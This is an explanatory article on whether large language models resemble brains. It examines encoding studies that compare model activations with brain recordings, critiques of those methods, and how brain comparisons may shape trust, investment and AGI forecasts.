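# Do language models resemble brains, and how does saying so affect AGI forecasts, public trust and investment?

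## The brain comparison and the effects claimed for it

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are neural networks, a kind of program named after the nervous system, and the comparison with brains is as old as the name. Some researchers and writers treat the comparison as something close to a scientific finding. Others think it is false and that repeating it leads users to trust chatbots too much, companies to deploy them too early, and investors to expect more than they will get.

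In January 2026 Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist and former staff writer at Quanta Magazine, argued for the comparison in Foom, a website about AI safety. His article, *Language models resemble more than just language cortex*, reported on a study by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) compared the internal signals of language models with recordings from the brain's language areas. Rorvig wrote that results like these support a view of commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like" and as the first "synthetic braintech". In an extract in Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* (2026), he concedes that the models have no direct counterpart to the biochemical signalling on which nervous systems depend. If the comparison is still valid, he writes, people are surrounding themselves with a technology made of components similar to the brain's. Badr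 AlKhamissi, the study's first author, told him that the similarity is probably still growing, but added, "We're not 100% sure about it."

The same month, the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie argued more or less the opposite in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press. They call the framing of these systems as humanlike "misleading at best, deadly at worst". They object to words such as "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "hallucinating", which they think hide limitations that set the systems fundamentally apart from human cognition. They want people to describe what they use a system for instead of crediting it with skills.

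These two positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Rorvig's evidence concerns signals, while Bender and Inie are mostly worried about how language affects the people who hear it. Someone could accept every correlation in the study and still think "brain-like" is a bad phrase to use with the public. Whether the description is true doesn't determine its effect, because readers can take a true description to mean more than it does, and a false one may not affect them.

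Anthropomorphic framing means describing or designing a machine as if it had human traits such as thinking, wanting or understanding. Brain framing, found in Rorvig's article, is a narrower kind that presents a model as working like a brain or being built like one. Most of Bender and Inie's examples are anthropomorphic without mentioning brains, so evidence about anthropomorphic framing in general doesn't automatically apply to brain framing.

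### What a language model does, and why people call it "neural"

An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own; one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can represent some of the token's possible meanings. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention adds information from the earlier text to each one. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks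 a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

This design is the transformer, and it underlies all modern LLMs. Training on very large amounts of text produced models that can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. A thinking model, or reasoning model, gets one more round of training, which teaches it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Those steps are also tokens, and the answer depends on them as it does on the rest of the text. Bavaresco, in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, suggests "think-token-augmented next-word prediction" as a literal name, without seriously hoping that anyone will adopt it. This name describes the task and the output but leaves open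 what happens in between.

The word "neural" goes back to a paper about nerves. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the premise that a neuron either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. In their model a neuron fires if enough of the excitatory connections onto it were active one time step earlier and no inhibitory connection was. They showed that nets of such units can realise a large class of logical expressions. One of their examples is an illusion: a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, and one that stays there feels cold. Let N1 and N2 stand for the firing of a heat receptor and a cold receptor, and N3 and N4 for the firing of the neurons that go with feeling heat and feeling cold. Then, at time t:

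N3(t) = N1(t−1) or [N2(t−3) and not N2(t−2)]

N4(t) = N2(t−2) and N2(t−1)

A few correctly wired neurons satisfy both lines. McCulloch and Pitts knew that living neural nets learn and that theirs did not. They replaced nets that change with fictitious ones that had fixed connections and equivalent behaviour, and wrote that neither of them regarded this formal equivalence as "a factual explanation".

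Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces learning in artificial neural networks to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that use strengthens neural pathways. Engineers turned this into adjustable weights, numbers that set how much each input counts. An artificial neuron in a present-day network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Brain cells are far more complex and varied. A human brain has 86 billion of them, they differ in shape and in the chemicals they release, and a modern deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single one. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, calls the artificial versions "caricatures of biological neurons". Backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, did not come directly from neuroscience.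 The name "neural network" reflects the idea's origins and is therefore poor evidence of how much an LLM resembles a brain today.

### Three senses of "resembles a brain"

In *It works like the brain. So?*, Cronin (2014) jokingly proposed a drinking game in which players take a shot whenever an article describes an AI system as working "like the brain". He argued that a system can be like the brain in many ways, only a fraction of which will matter. Bavaresco asks which part of the brain the speaker has in mind, since the hippocampus handles memory and area V1 handles simple visual features. Bavaresco also asks what level of description the speaker means, since neuroscientists study single cells, populations of cells, connections between regions and the effects of injury.

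Cognitive scientists often analyse a system at three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies these levels to LLMs and places the network's weights and units at the implementational level. Claims that LLMs resemble brains can be divided in roughly the same way, into claims of similar behaviour, similar internal representations and similar mechanism.

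Similar behaviour means that a model and a person respond alike to the same input, which is what Alan Turing's test examines. High scores are weak evidence of it, because a model must also have trouble where people do. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) give an example in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*. Language models are good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the improbability a model assigns to each word, which should track how long readers spend on it, underestimates their difficulty with garden-path sentences, which readers initially misanalyse. Superhuman ability also counts against similarity, because it makes a machine easy to tell from a person, as Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) observe in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Much loose talk about brain-like AI confuses resemblance with ability.

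A language model and a brain have similar internal representations when patterns of activity in one line up with patterns in the other. Researchers test for this because two systems can produce the same output through very different internal processes. Volunteers read or listen to sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and researchers feed the same sentences to a model. They then fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's internal activations, and test it on recordings not used for fitting. The brain score measures how well the predictions match, usually as a correlation. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would not predict them perfectly, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. Dividing a hypothetical correlation of 0.3 by a ceiling of 0.5 gives a score of 0.6.

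For LLMs, the recordings usually come from the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. This is a small part of what people mean by "the brain". AlKhamissi and colleagues note that injuries confined to it can destroy language while sparing mathematics and general reasoning. There is also no agreed score at which a model counts as brain-like, so the field has no standard for judging whether a model is "profoundly brain-like". Feather and colleagues propose that a model should differ from a brain no more than one person's brain differs from another's, in both behaviour and internal activity.

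The strongest claim is that language models and brains work by similar mechanisms. This requires the model's parts and their interactions to correspond to those that produce the behaviour in the brain. Good prediction does not establish this, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the movements of the planets well despite wrongly placing the Earth at the centre. Suzuki and Sugawara apply a standard from the philosophy of neuroscience. First, the model must take the same type of input as people, perform the relevant task and predict how people behave on it. Second, the mapping from model to brain must use the same kind of transformation that relates one individual's brain to another's.

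They accept that some image-recognition networks pass, because their lower, middle and higher layers line up with successive stages of the visual system. They think it is too early to say the same of LLMs. Children learn their language from under 100 million words by about age 13, while standard LLMs train on at least thousands of times more text. Neuroscientists also have no settled sequence of processing stages for language to compare with a model's layers. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) gives much the same assessment of existing studies, that correlations between models and brains show functional similarity but don't prove a shared mechanism. A more direct way to study mechanism is ablation, in which researchers disable or replace chosen parts of a model to see which abilities suffer, much as neurologists learn from brain injuries.

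Rorvig's article moves from signal correlations, which are evidence about representations, to "similar components", which is a claim about mechanism, and he makes that step conditional with an "if". Bender and Inie also make a claim about mechanism when they assert a fundamental difference. The lack of a standard for confirming a correspondence weakens their claim too, since being unable to confirm one doesn't show that none exists. Keller and Eisenmann list many differences between LLMs and people but still think it premature to dismiss machine understanding outright.

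### From words to harm, and from words to a funding collapse

Critics predict two kinds of bad result if people keep calling language models brain-like. Each prediction requires every step in a chain of causes to happen.

One proposed chain of effects runs through users and organisations. In its first step, people who hear that a chatbot thinks like a brain rate its abilities higher than people who hear that it predicts text. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated more competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This gives the first step some support, but the research concerns a label that hardly anyone can now avoid and provides little evidence about brain comparisons.

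Beliefs about a system must then change what people do. Researchers distinguish trust, which is what people say they believe about a system, from reliance, which is whether they act on its output, because someone can say they trust a chatbot a great deal and still check every answer. For a hospital or a ministry, the equivalent of reliance is deployment. Managers who think a system is more capable deploy it sooner and with fewer checks.

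Relying on a system does harm only when it is overreliance, which means acting on wrong output or using the system for a task it is unsuited to. The harm done by the brain comparison therefore depends on how well the systems work, and people could be justified in relying on them even if the comparison is false. The comparison might also frighten some people, who may well then use the systems less. Rorvig thought brain resemblance confirmed the technology's risks as well as its capabilities, and Bavaresco expects the word "thinking" to make some people worry about sentient machines.

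Brain comparisons can also affect investment. Many of them come from people with something to sell. The Star's *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that programming an AI is like programming a person. In Semafor's *New AI research claims to be getting closer to modeling human brain*, the startup Pathway presents a new kind of transformer as closer to how brains work, though the reporter adds that such comparisons are often "a bit of a stretch". Investors, customers and public funders who believe these claims come to expect humanlike performance. The products may be quite useful but still disappoint them by falling short of that expectation. The funders then withdraw, and if the fall in funding and interest lasts, the result is an AI winter.

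Bender and Inie make the first half of this argument when they write that humanlike language oversells systems likely to under-deliver. They do not predict an AI winter, and the later steps need their own evidence. Investors may watch revenue and ignore metaphors, and disappointed funders may keep paying because their rivals do. A winter can also have other causes. Quanta Magazine attributes the neglect of the perceptron, an early learning machine, to weak computers and a lack of funding.

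Both chains can be true at once. Bad chatbot advice could harm patients in the same year that investors pull out, and publicity about the harm might contribute to the investors' disappointment. It is also possible that neither is true, if audiences dismiss brain comparisons as marketing or if the systems turn out about as good as the comparisons imply. Evidence for one chain is not evidence for the other, because a trust experiment with chatbot users doesn't measure how venture capitalists behave. The chains also differ in timing, since overreliance persists as long as people believe in the systems, while an AI winter begins when funders stop believing in them.

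### Two questions about AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Forecasters may take language models' resemblance to brains as evidence that AGI is near. Describing the models as brain-like may also hasten or delay AGI itself, by changing what people fund and build.

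The Star quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as arguing that AI will in time do everything people can because "the brain is a biological computer." The cognitive neuroscience researcher who wrote the article objects that brains do not learn, think or recall as AI does. Even if Sutskever's premise is right, it suggests only that some computer could do what a brain does, whether or not LLMs resemble brains in any other way, and it gives no date. To predict that this will happen soon, a forecaster also has to believe that LLMs already share with brains the principles that matter and that little is missing.

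Language models' differences from the brain are also weak evidence that AGI is far off. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes AI as moving away from neuroscience as it succeeds, with transformers that are surprisingly powerful but strikingly unlike brains. They have no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time, by its account. If engineers got this far by ignoring the brain, they may get further the same way. The host of Microsoft's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* asks whether LLMs are on a path to surpass humans or whether LLMs and brains are so different in architecture that each excels at different things. In the second case, it would be hard to give a single date for AGI, because a system could surpass people on many tasks and never match them on the rest.

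Calling language models synthetic brains could hasten AGI by attracting capital, computing power and researchers. It could also delay AGI by inflating expectations that end in an AI winter. The comparison may also steer research towards copying the brain, and it is hard to say whether that would help, since, as Bavaresco complains, brain-inspired ideas that fail mostly go unpublished. Forecasts are a poor guide to these effects, because the comparison could persuade forecasters to predict AGI years earlier without changing when it arrives.

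## Brain recordings compared with language models

Most of the evidence that language models resemble brains comes from encoding models, which use a language model's internal activations to predict a person's brain activity. Almost nobody in the field disputes that these predictions beat chance in many experiments, but researchers disagree about why. Language models and brains may process language on similar principles, or both may simply track how many words the person has just heard.

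### How an encoding study works

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) followed a fairly typical procedure in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used public brain recordings of volunteers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, about an hour and a half long, in nine runs of roughly ten minutes. The recordings were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in the blood that follow nerve activity a few seconds later. The scanner took an image of the whole brain every two seconds. Yang and colleagues averaged the signal within each of 416 regions, which gave them a series of measurements over time for each region in each listener.

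They then ran the audiobook's text through a language model and recorded the vector that each layer produced for each word. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Words arrive faster than scans, and the blood responds slowly, so the researchers spread each word's numbers over the following seconds in the shape of a typical blood response. This gave every scan 768 numbers from each layer of the model and 416 measurements from the brain.

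A regression connects the two. For one brain region, it looks for 768 weights that turn the model's numbers into something close to the measured signal. With so many weights an ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise, so researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It picks the weights w that minimise

sum over scans t of (y(t) − w·x(t))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

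where y(t) is the measured signal, x(t) is the list of numbers from the model, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Yang and colleagues fitted the weights on eight of the runs and used them to predict the ninth. They repeated this until each run had served once as the test. The brain score of a region was the average correlation between the predicted and measured signals over the nine tests.

These correlations are small. When Yang and colleagues averaged them over large brain networks, the best layers reached between 0.016 and 0.038. Noise is much of the reason they are so low, and the noise ceiling is meant to account for it. AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose study Rorvig's article reported, estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from everyone else's and extrapolating to an infinite number of people.

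An invented example shows how much a language model's apparent success depends on what a researcher compares it with. Suppose the noise ceiling is an R² of 0.09, where R² is the share of variation in the signal that the predictions account for. A language model alone reaches 0.033, or 37% of the ceiling. Simple features, such as the number of words spoken during each scan, reach 0.030, and a regression that uses both reaches 0.036. Adding the model to the simple features therefore gains only 0.006, or 7% of the ceiling. The simple features also predict the other 0.027 of the model's 0.033.

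Both percentages are correct, and a headline could use either. The regression can't determine whether the overlap comes from speech rate or from a deeper similarity between the brain and the model. A brain region might follow the rate of speech, and the model's activations might also reflect it, without any deeper similarity between them. The percentage also depends on the unit. If the researcher reported correlations instead of R², the invented model would score about 0.18 against a ceiling of 0.30, which is 61%.

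### The founding results

In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models against three sets of brain recordings, in what became the most cited paper of its kind. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. GPT2-XL, a 2019 model trained to predict the next word, did best. In one dataset it reached 100% of the noise ceiling, the estimated maximum variation a model could explain given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. Untrained transformers, with random weights, did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain probably works by predicting upcoming words, and that something in the transformer's design may make its computation more like the brain's.

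Two 2022 papers strengthened the case with other recordings. Caucheteux and King recorded 100 people with fMRI and 95 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They also found that models that are better at predicting words are better at predicting brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes placed on the brain's surface, and compared GPT-2's contextual vectors with static ones. A static vector is the same wherever a word occurs, so "bat" has the same vector in a sentence about baseball as in one about caves. The contextual vectors predicted the signal at more electrodes, and at some of them captured variation that static vectors missed. Static vectors still predicted the signal at many electrodes, which later critics pointed out.

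When a model trained to predict the next word matches brain signals, the match looks like good evidence for predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly guesses what comes next. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offered another explanation. A model trained to predict words has to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and predicting brain activity may be one of them. The match would then appear even if brains learned those features in some other way.

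In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues argued that models and the brain's language network must correspond to some extent, but they did not claim a one-to-one match. Models also learn to predict things that aren't part of human linguistic skill, such as where a line break will fall.

### A match that stops growing early in training

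If language models became more capable by becoming more like brains, their brain scores should rise during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They used eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared 34 snapshots of each, up to about 300 billion tokens of training text, with five sets of brain recordings. In each model they selected 128 units the way neuroscientists locate the brain's language network, by finding those that respond more to sentences than to a control such as lists of non-words.

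They also gave the snapshots two kinds of language test. Tests of formal competence cover the rules of language. One of them has 67 tasks, each with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, and only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. Tests of functional competence cover what people do with language, and those used here included tests of world knowledge and of reasoning about social and physical situations.

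The models' match with the brain did not change over about the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or fell. By the peak, the models had processed less than 3% of their training text. Formal competence levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept rising. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better than smaller ones when the researchers compared the same number of units.

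The link between next-word prediction and brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues had relied on, was strong up to about 2 billion training tokens and then faded. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the models with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, models that better matched the reading times also better matched the brain recordings. Later this relationship disappeared, and in larger models it reversed.

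So the abilities that make a chatbot useful beyond producing grammatical sentences improved while this measure of brain resemblance stayed flat. That is a problem for explanations that attribute the models' success to their similarity to the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues think the language network mainly deals with linguistic form, and that world knowledge and reasoning depend on other parts of the brain. The models may still be growing more similar to those parts. AlKhamissi told Rorvig that the similarity is probably still increasing, but supporting that claim would require evidence about those parts, which the study leaves to future work. The study's recordings also come only from experiments in English.

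In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used smaller Pythia models and recordings of five people reading 1,000 sentences. Their scores rose with training in every language region. This may be compatible with the early peak, because ten of their 19 snapshots come from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, so much of the rise falls in the stretch where AlKhamissi and colleagues also found one. In Liu and colleagues' largest model, the activations that fit best came from the middle and upper layers, where the vector changes direction less sharply from one token to the next.

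### Sentence length, position and shuffled scans

The most damaging criticism of the founding results is about how researchers split their data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They focused on one in which people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, with one scan for each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the scans before splitting them into fitting and test data, so the second sentence of a passage could end up in the fitting data and the third in the test data.

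Scans taken close together resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with language. A regression can therefore predict the signal for a test sentence just by linking it to neighbouring sentences and predicting a similar signal. Feghhi and colleagues tested this with features that had no linguistic content. The features gave each passage its own arbitrary pattern and made sentences within a passage similar to each other. On shuffled data, they beat GPT2-XL. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments, and 62.7% in the other.

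When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. The middle layers scored best, whereas the early and late layers had scored best on shuffled data. The correlation between the two patterns was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. The choice of test could therefore nearly reverse a scientist's conclusion about which layers most resemble the brain.

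Feghhi and colleagues then used the same stricter method to test which features could replace GPT2-XL in predicting brain recordings. They started with each sentence's length and position in the passage, then added more complicated information step by step. The figures are R² values, averaged over participants.

| Features used to predict brain activity | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
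| GPT2-XL alone | 0.0315 | 0.0371 | 0.0343 |
| Sentence length and position | 0.0134 | 0.0314 | 0.0224 |
| The same, plus static word vectors | 0.0248 | 0.0395 | 0.0322 |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 0.0268 | 0.0425 | 0.0347 |
| All of these, plus GPT2-XL | 0.0319 | 0.0449 | 0.0384 |

Length, position and static word vectors together reach 94% of GPT2-XL's average score, and in the second experiment they score higher than it does, though they ignore almost everything about how words combine. GPT2-XL adds 0.0037 when all the other features are already in the regression. The sentence-structure features in the fourth row come from a language model's activations, so that row is not a fully independent comparison. The third row doesn't have this weakness, because its result held when Feghhi and colleagues used an older kind of static vector that isn't derived from transformers.

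Sentence length and position could also explain why models with random weights do so well. Adding up an untrained model's activations over a sentence gives a total that grows with the sentence's length, and the model's position codes make activations similar for sentences at the same place in a passage. Length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and all of it in the other, which casts doubt on the idea that the transformer's design is itself brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who did hold out whole topics, still found that untrained models score about half as high as trained ones, and they credit the way a transformer integrates context. But they traced the effect to attention combined with position codes, so position in the text may explain some of their result too.

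The other two datasets provided no stronger evidence that language models resemble brains. In one, recorded with electrodes while people read single sentences, a word's position in its sentence predicted brain activity 91% as well as GPT2-XL did. In the other, recorded while people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once the researchers stopped splitting stories between training and test data.

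Hadidi and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the analysis to dozens of models in a peer-reviewed paper in April 2026. Under strict splits, they found no consistent advantage for next-word predictors over models that use context from both directions, or over recurrent networks, an older design. One of the original findings held up. Static word vectors on their own did worse than every contextual model on all three datasets, so a model's handling of context contributes something to its match with brain recordings. Hadidi and colleagues list many studies that avoid the problems they describe, and say their paper is not a blanket critique of the field.

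The main reply is *Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025), a review of a draft of that paper. Nastase calls the criticism of shuffled data "unequivocally correct" but worries that readers will dismiss the rest of the field too. Nastase checked a list of well-known studies and found that most, including those by Caucheteux and King and by Goldstein and colleagues, had not shuffled their data. Nastase co-authored several of these studies and admits that the selection is biased. Nastase also points out that the disputed datasets are small, with ten, five and five participants, and that two of them consist of short or isolated sentences, which may give a language model little information to use.

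On this evidence, Schrimpf and colleagues' data do not support a link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity. The link has better support elsewhere. Nastase reports that Antonello and Huth found it in people who had each listened to five hours of stories, although they used the finding for a different purpose. Feghhi and colleagues had already conceded that a model's advantage over simple features might be much larger in datasets with that much material per person.

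### Layers, context and static words

Yang and colleagues' study avoids the main faults of the disputed studies. It has 112 listeners (49 heard the story in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French), and it always tests predictions on a complete run held out from fitting. The language model's activations still predicted activity well in a wide network of regions, including some deep inside the brain, and these regions overlapped heavily across the three languages.

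The study also tested a popular interpretation of brain scores, that a transformer's layers follow roughly the same order as the brain's stages of processing. Some researchers had reported that a model's early layers best predict regions that handle sound, while its deeper layers best predict regions that handle meaning. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this ordering. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ reliably in their scores. Each region had a layer that predicted it best, but these layers formed no consistent progression across the languages. The vectors changed from layer to layer, so the flat scores can't be due to the layers having near-identical vectors. Two next-word predictors, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral, showed no simple progression either, though Mistral's layers differed more.

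Context added little to predictions of brain activity. FastText, whose word vectors don't change with context, matched or beat multilingual BERT in all three languages. The two also differ in training and vocabulary, so a cleaner test of context compares BERT's last layer with its own input layer, where words have not yet affected each other. In English, the last layer predicted some activity that the input layer could not in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input layer predicted nothing that the last layer could not in any region. Those 46 regions did not match the ones that neuroscientists associate with understanding context.

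Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain scores mostly reflect information about word meanings, which a transformer preserves from its first layer to its last. This would explain why many different models score about equally well and why the choice of layer matters so little. They also tested two explanations based on how a model computes, by tracking how well each layer predicts words and how much it compresses its information. Neither measure changed across layers in the same way as the brain scores.

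Their method probably understates the effect of context, because they gave the model only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and *The Little Prince* is a simple story told in order. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) gave their models more context. They used recordings of seven Japanese speakers conversing inside the scanner, roughly two and a half to four hours per person, and three models with 8 to 21 billion weights that had been trained further for conversation. Scores rose as the preceding dialogue increased from one second to 32, and were highest in the middle layers. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they found that the scores closely followed a measure of how complex each layer's activations are.

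The two studies differ in language, task, model size and number of people, so it is hard to say which difference explains their differing results. Nakagi and colleagues varied the amount of context, which doesn't show how static vectors would have done on the same conversations. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that Yang and colleagues' flat results across layers hold for language models in general.

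### Trying to explain the match away

In one experiment, a language model had a high brain score for a reason unrelated to understanding. Models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Mariya Toneva's research group suspected that word length explained this, because words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay in The Transmitter, Toneva (2026) describes how the group located the information about word length inside a language model and removed it. The model's ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished".

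Neuroscientists knew enough about the auditory cortex to find the score suspicious. They know much less about how the brain handles meaning, so a similar hidden correlation would be harder to notice in research on meaning. The result does not mean that word length also explains the match with the language network, which lies outside the auditory cortex and responds to more than sound.

Other controls support the resemblance between language models and brains. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, compared 19 transformers trained on text with three trained on protein data, which had a similar design and the same training task as some of the text models. The protein models showed no match with the recordings, so a transformer has to be trained on language to match them. Parra also found that deleting the models' position codes, which carry information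 about word order, lowered scores by up to 0.4. That could mean that both brains and models are sensitive to sentence structure. But the recordings are from the second experiment in the table above, where sentence length and position alone reached 0.0314 against GPT2-XL's 0.0371. Deleting position codes also removes some of that information, which might partly explain the lower scores.

The strictest test so far also has the most serious weaknesses. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposed a procedure called L-PACT, which a comparison between a model and a brain must pass at four levels:

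- The model's activations must predict new recordings better than simple features do, and better than deliberately spoiled data, such as activations shifted in time or random numbers of the same size.
- The pattern of the model's match across brain sites must resemble the way those sites relate to one another, again more closely than spoiled data manage.
- Removing one kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, must damage the matching predictions more than the others.
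- The score must come reasonably close to the level at which brain recordings agree with each other.

Jia applied this to electrode and MEG recordings and to six models. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four levels. Less strict rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, the model improved on the simple features in 196 of 414 prediction tests, but in all 196 some kind of spoiled data did at least as well.

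Jia checked whether the test could be passed at all, since a test that nothing passes might be broken. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four levels. In one dataset, recordings from one run passed the second level when Jia used them in place of the model and compared them with another run. In a second dataset, one person's recordings failed the same level when used in place of a model of another person's brain. We can learn very little from a language model's failure on the second dataset, because a human brain fails there too.

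Jia worked alone, on data that other people had already processed. Of the 146 comparisons, 134 come from a single MEG dataset, and only one of its runs was suitable for the second level. The largest model has 1.7 billion weights. Jia also acknowledges that spoiled data can absorb some genuine language-related signal, and that requiring a pass at every level turns partial evidence into a plain negative. Oddly, the models' raw correlation with the recordings was positive in only 35 of the 414 prediction tests. Most encoding studies find a weak positive match, and researchers then debate its cause. Because that match was mostly missing here, the test can't reveal much about what causes it. Jia's result is good evidence that loose rules produce false positives, but weak evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common.

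### What a brain score can and cannot show

If a model's score holds up on unseen stretches of data and exceeds what simple features achieve, the model's activations contain information that varies with the brain's response to language. Models trained on text have this information in at least three languages, and models trained on proteins lack it. Toneva's group adjusts models directly on brain recordings, a process it calls brain-tuning, and reports that the adjusted models predict brain activity in new people listening to new stories. Neuroscientists can use such models to form hypotheses about the brain, even if the models work quite differently from it.

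A good score doesn't show that a model and a brain produce the information in the same way. The regression can stretch, rotate and recombine a model's activations, so quite different models can fit the same data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this problem by simulation. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about images, generated artificial responses from each model, and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify the model that had produced them. The best-fitting model was sometimes the wrong one. They used images and behaviour instead of language and brain scans, but the linear fit is of the same general kind. If it can pick the wrong model even when the right one is a candidate, it is a weak guide to how the brain works, because the brain is not among the candidates.

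Percentages of the noise ceiling are also easy to misread. A model that reaches 100% has predicted everything the researchers consider predictable in a particular set of recordings, but it hasn't explained everything the brain region does. The recordings may come from people who read a few hundred short sentences, and most of the predictable variation may reflect sentence length. A low score doesn't prove that the model and the brain differ, because recordings can be too noisy or too few for any model to succeed.

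AlKhamissi and colleagues found that even the best scores within the language network fall below the ceiling. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that the brain responses a language model predicted badly mainly involved two themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about the physical world. Further training GPT2-XL on texts about those themes improved the match. Some of the gap therefore comes from what a particular model has learned and doesn't have to be permanent, though the recordings in that study came only from narrative stories.

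*Linguistics and Human Brain* notes that nearly all of these studies record healthy young adults who read or listen passively. This reliance on passive tasks is the largest gap in the evidence, because the scores don't show whether a model plans, infers or solves problems as people do. Those abilities are what people usually mean when they say a chatbot thinks like a brain. Testing for them requires recordings of people reasoning, and ablation experiments that show which parts of a model its reasoning depends on.

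## Reasoning compared in people and models, and ablation tests

People seem to do most of their reasoning outside the brain's language network, so researchers can learn little from recordings of that network about whether models reason as people do. Some have therefore recorded people's brain activity while they solve problems, and others have run ablations on language models.

### Language and reasoning in the human brain

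Like AlKhamissi and colleagues' tests, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* distinguishes formal from functional competence. Formal competence is enough to know that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence also requires reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other people. A model with only formal competence might use the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" correctly, yet fail to infer from it that better syntax means better semantics.

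Mahowald and colleagues drew this distinction because the brain seems to handle language separately from other kinds of thinking. The language network does not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Arithmetic, logic and code engage the multiple demand network, a set of regions active during many kinds of difficult task. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess and handle complicated social situations.

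The newest evidence comes from Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* that people do not think in natural language. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, people with severe language impairments could still do well on logical reasoning tasks, and brain scans showed that logical reasoning does not draw on the language areas.

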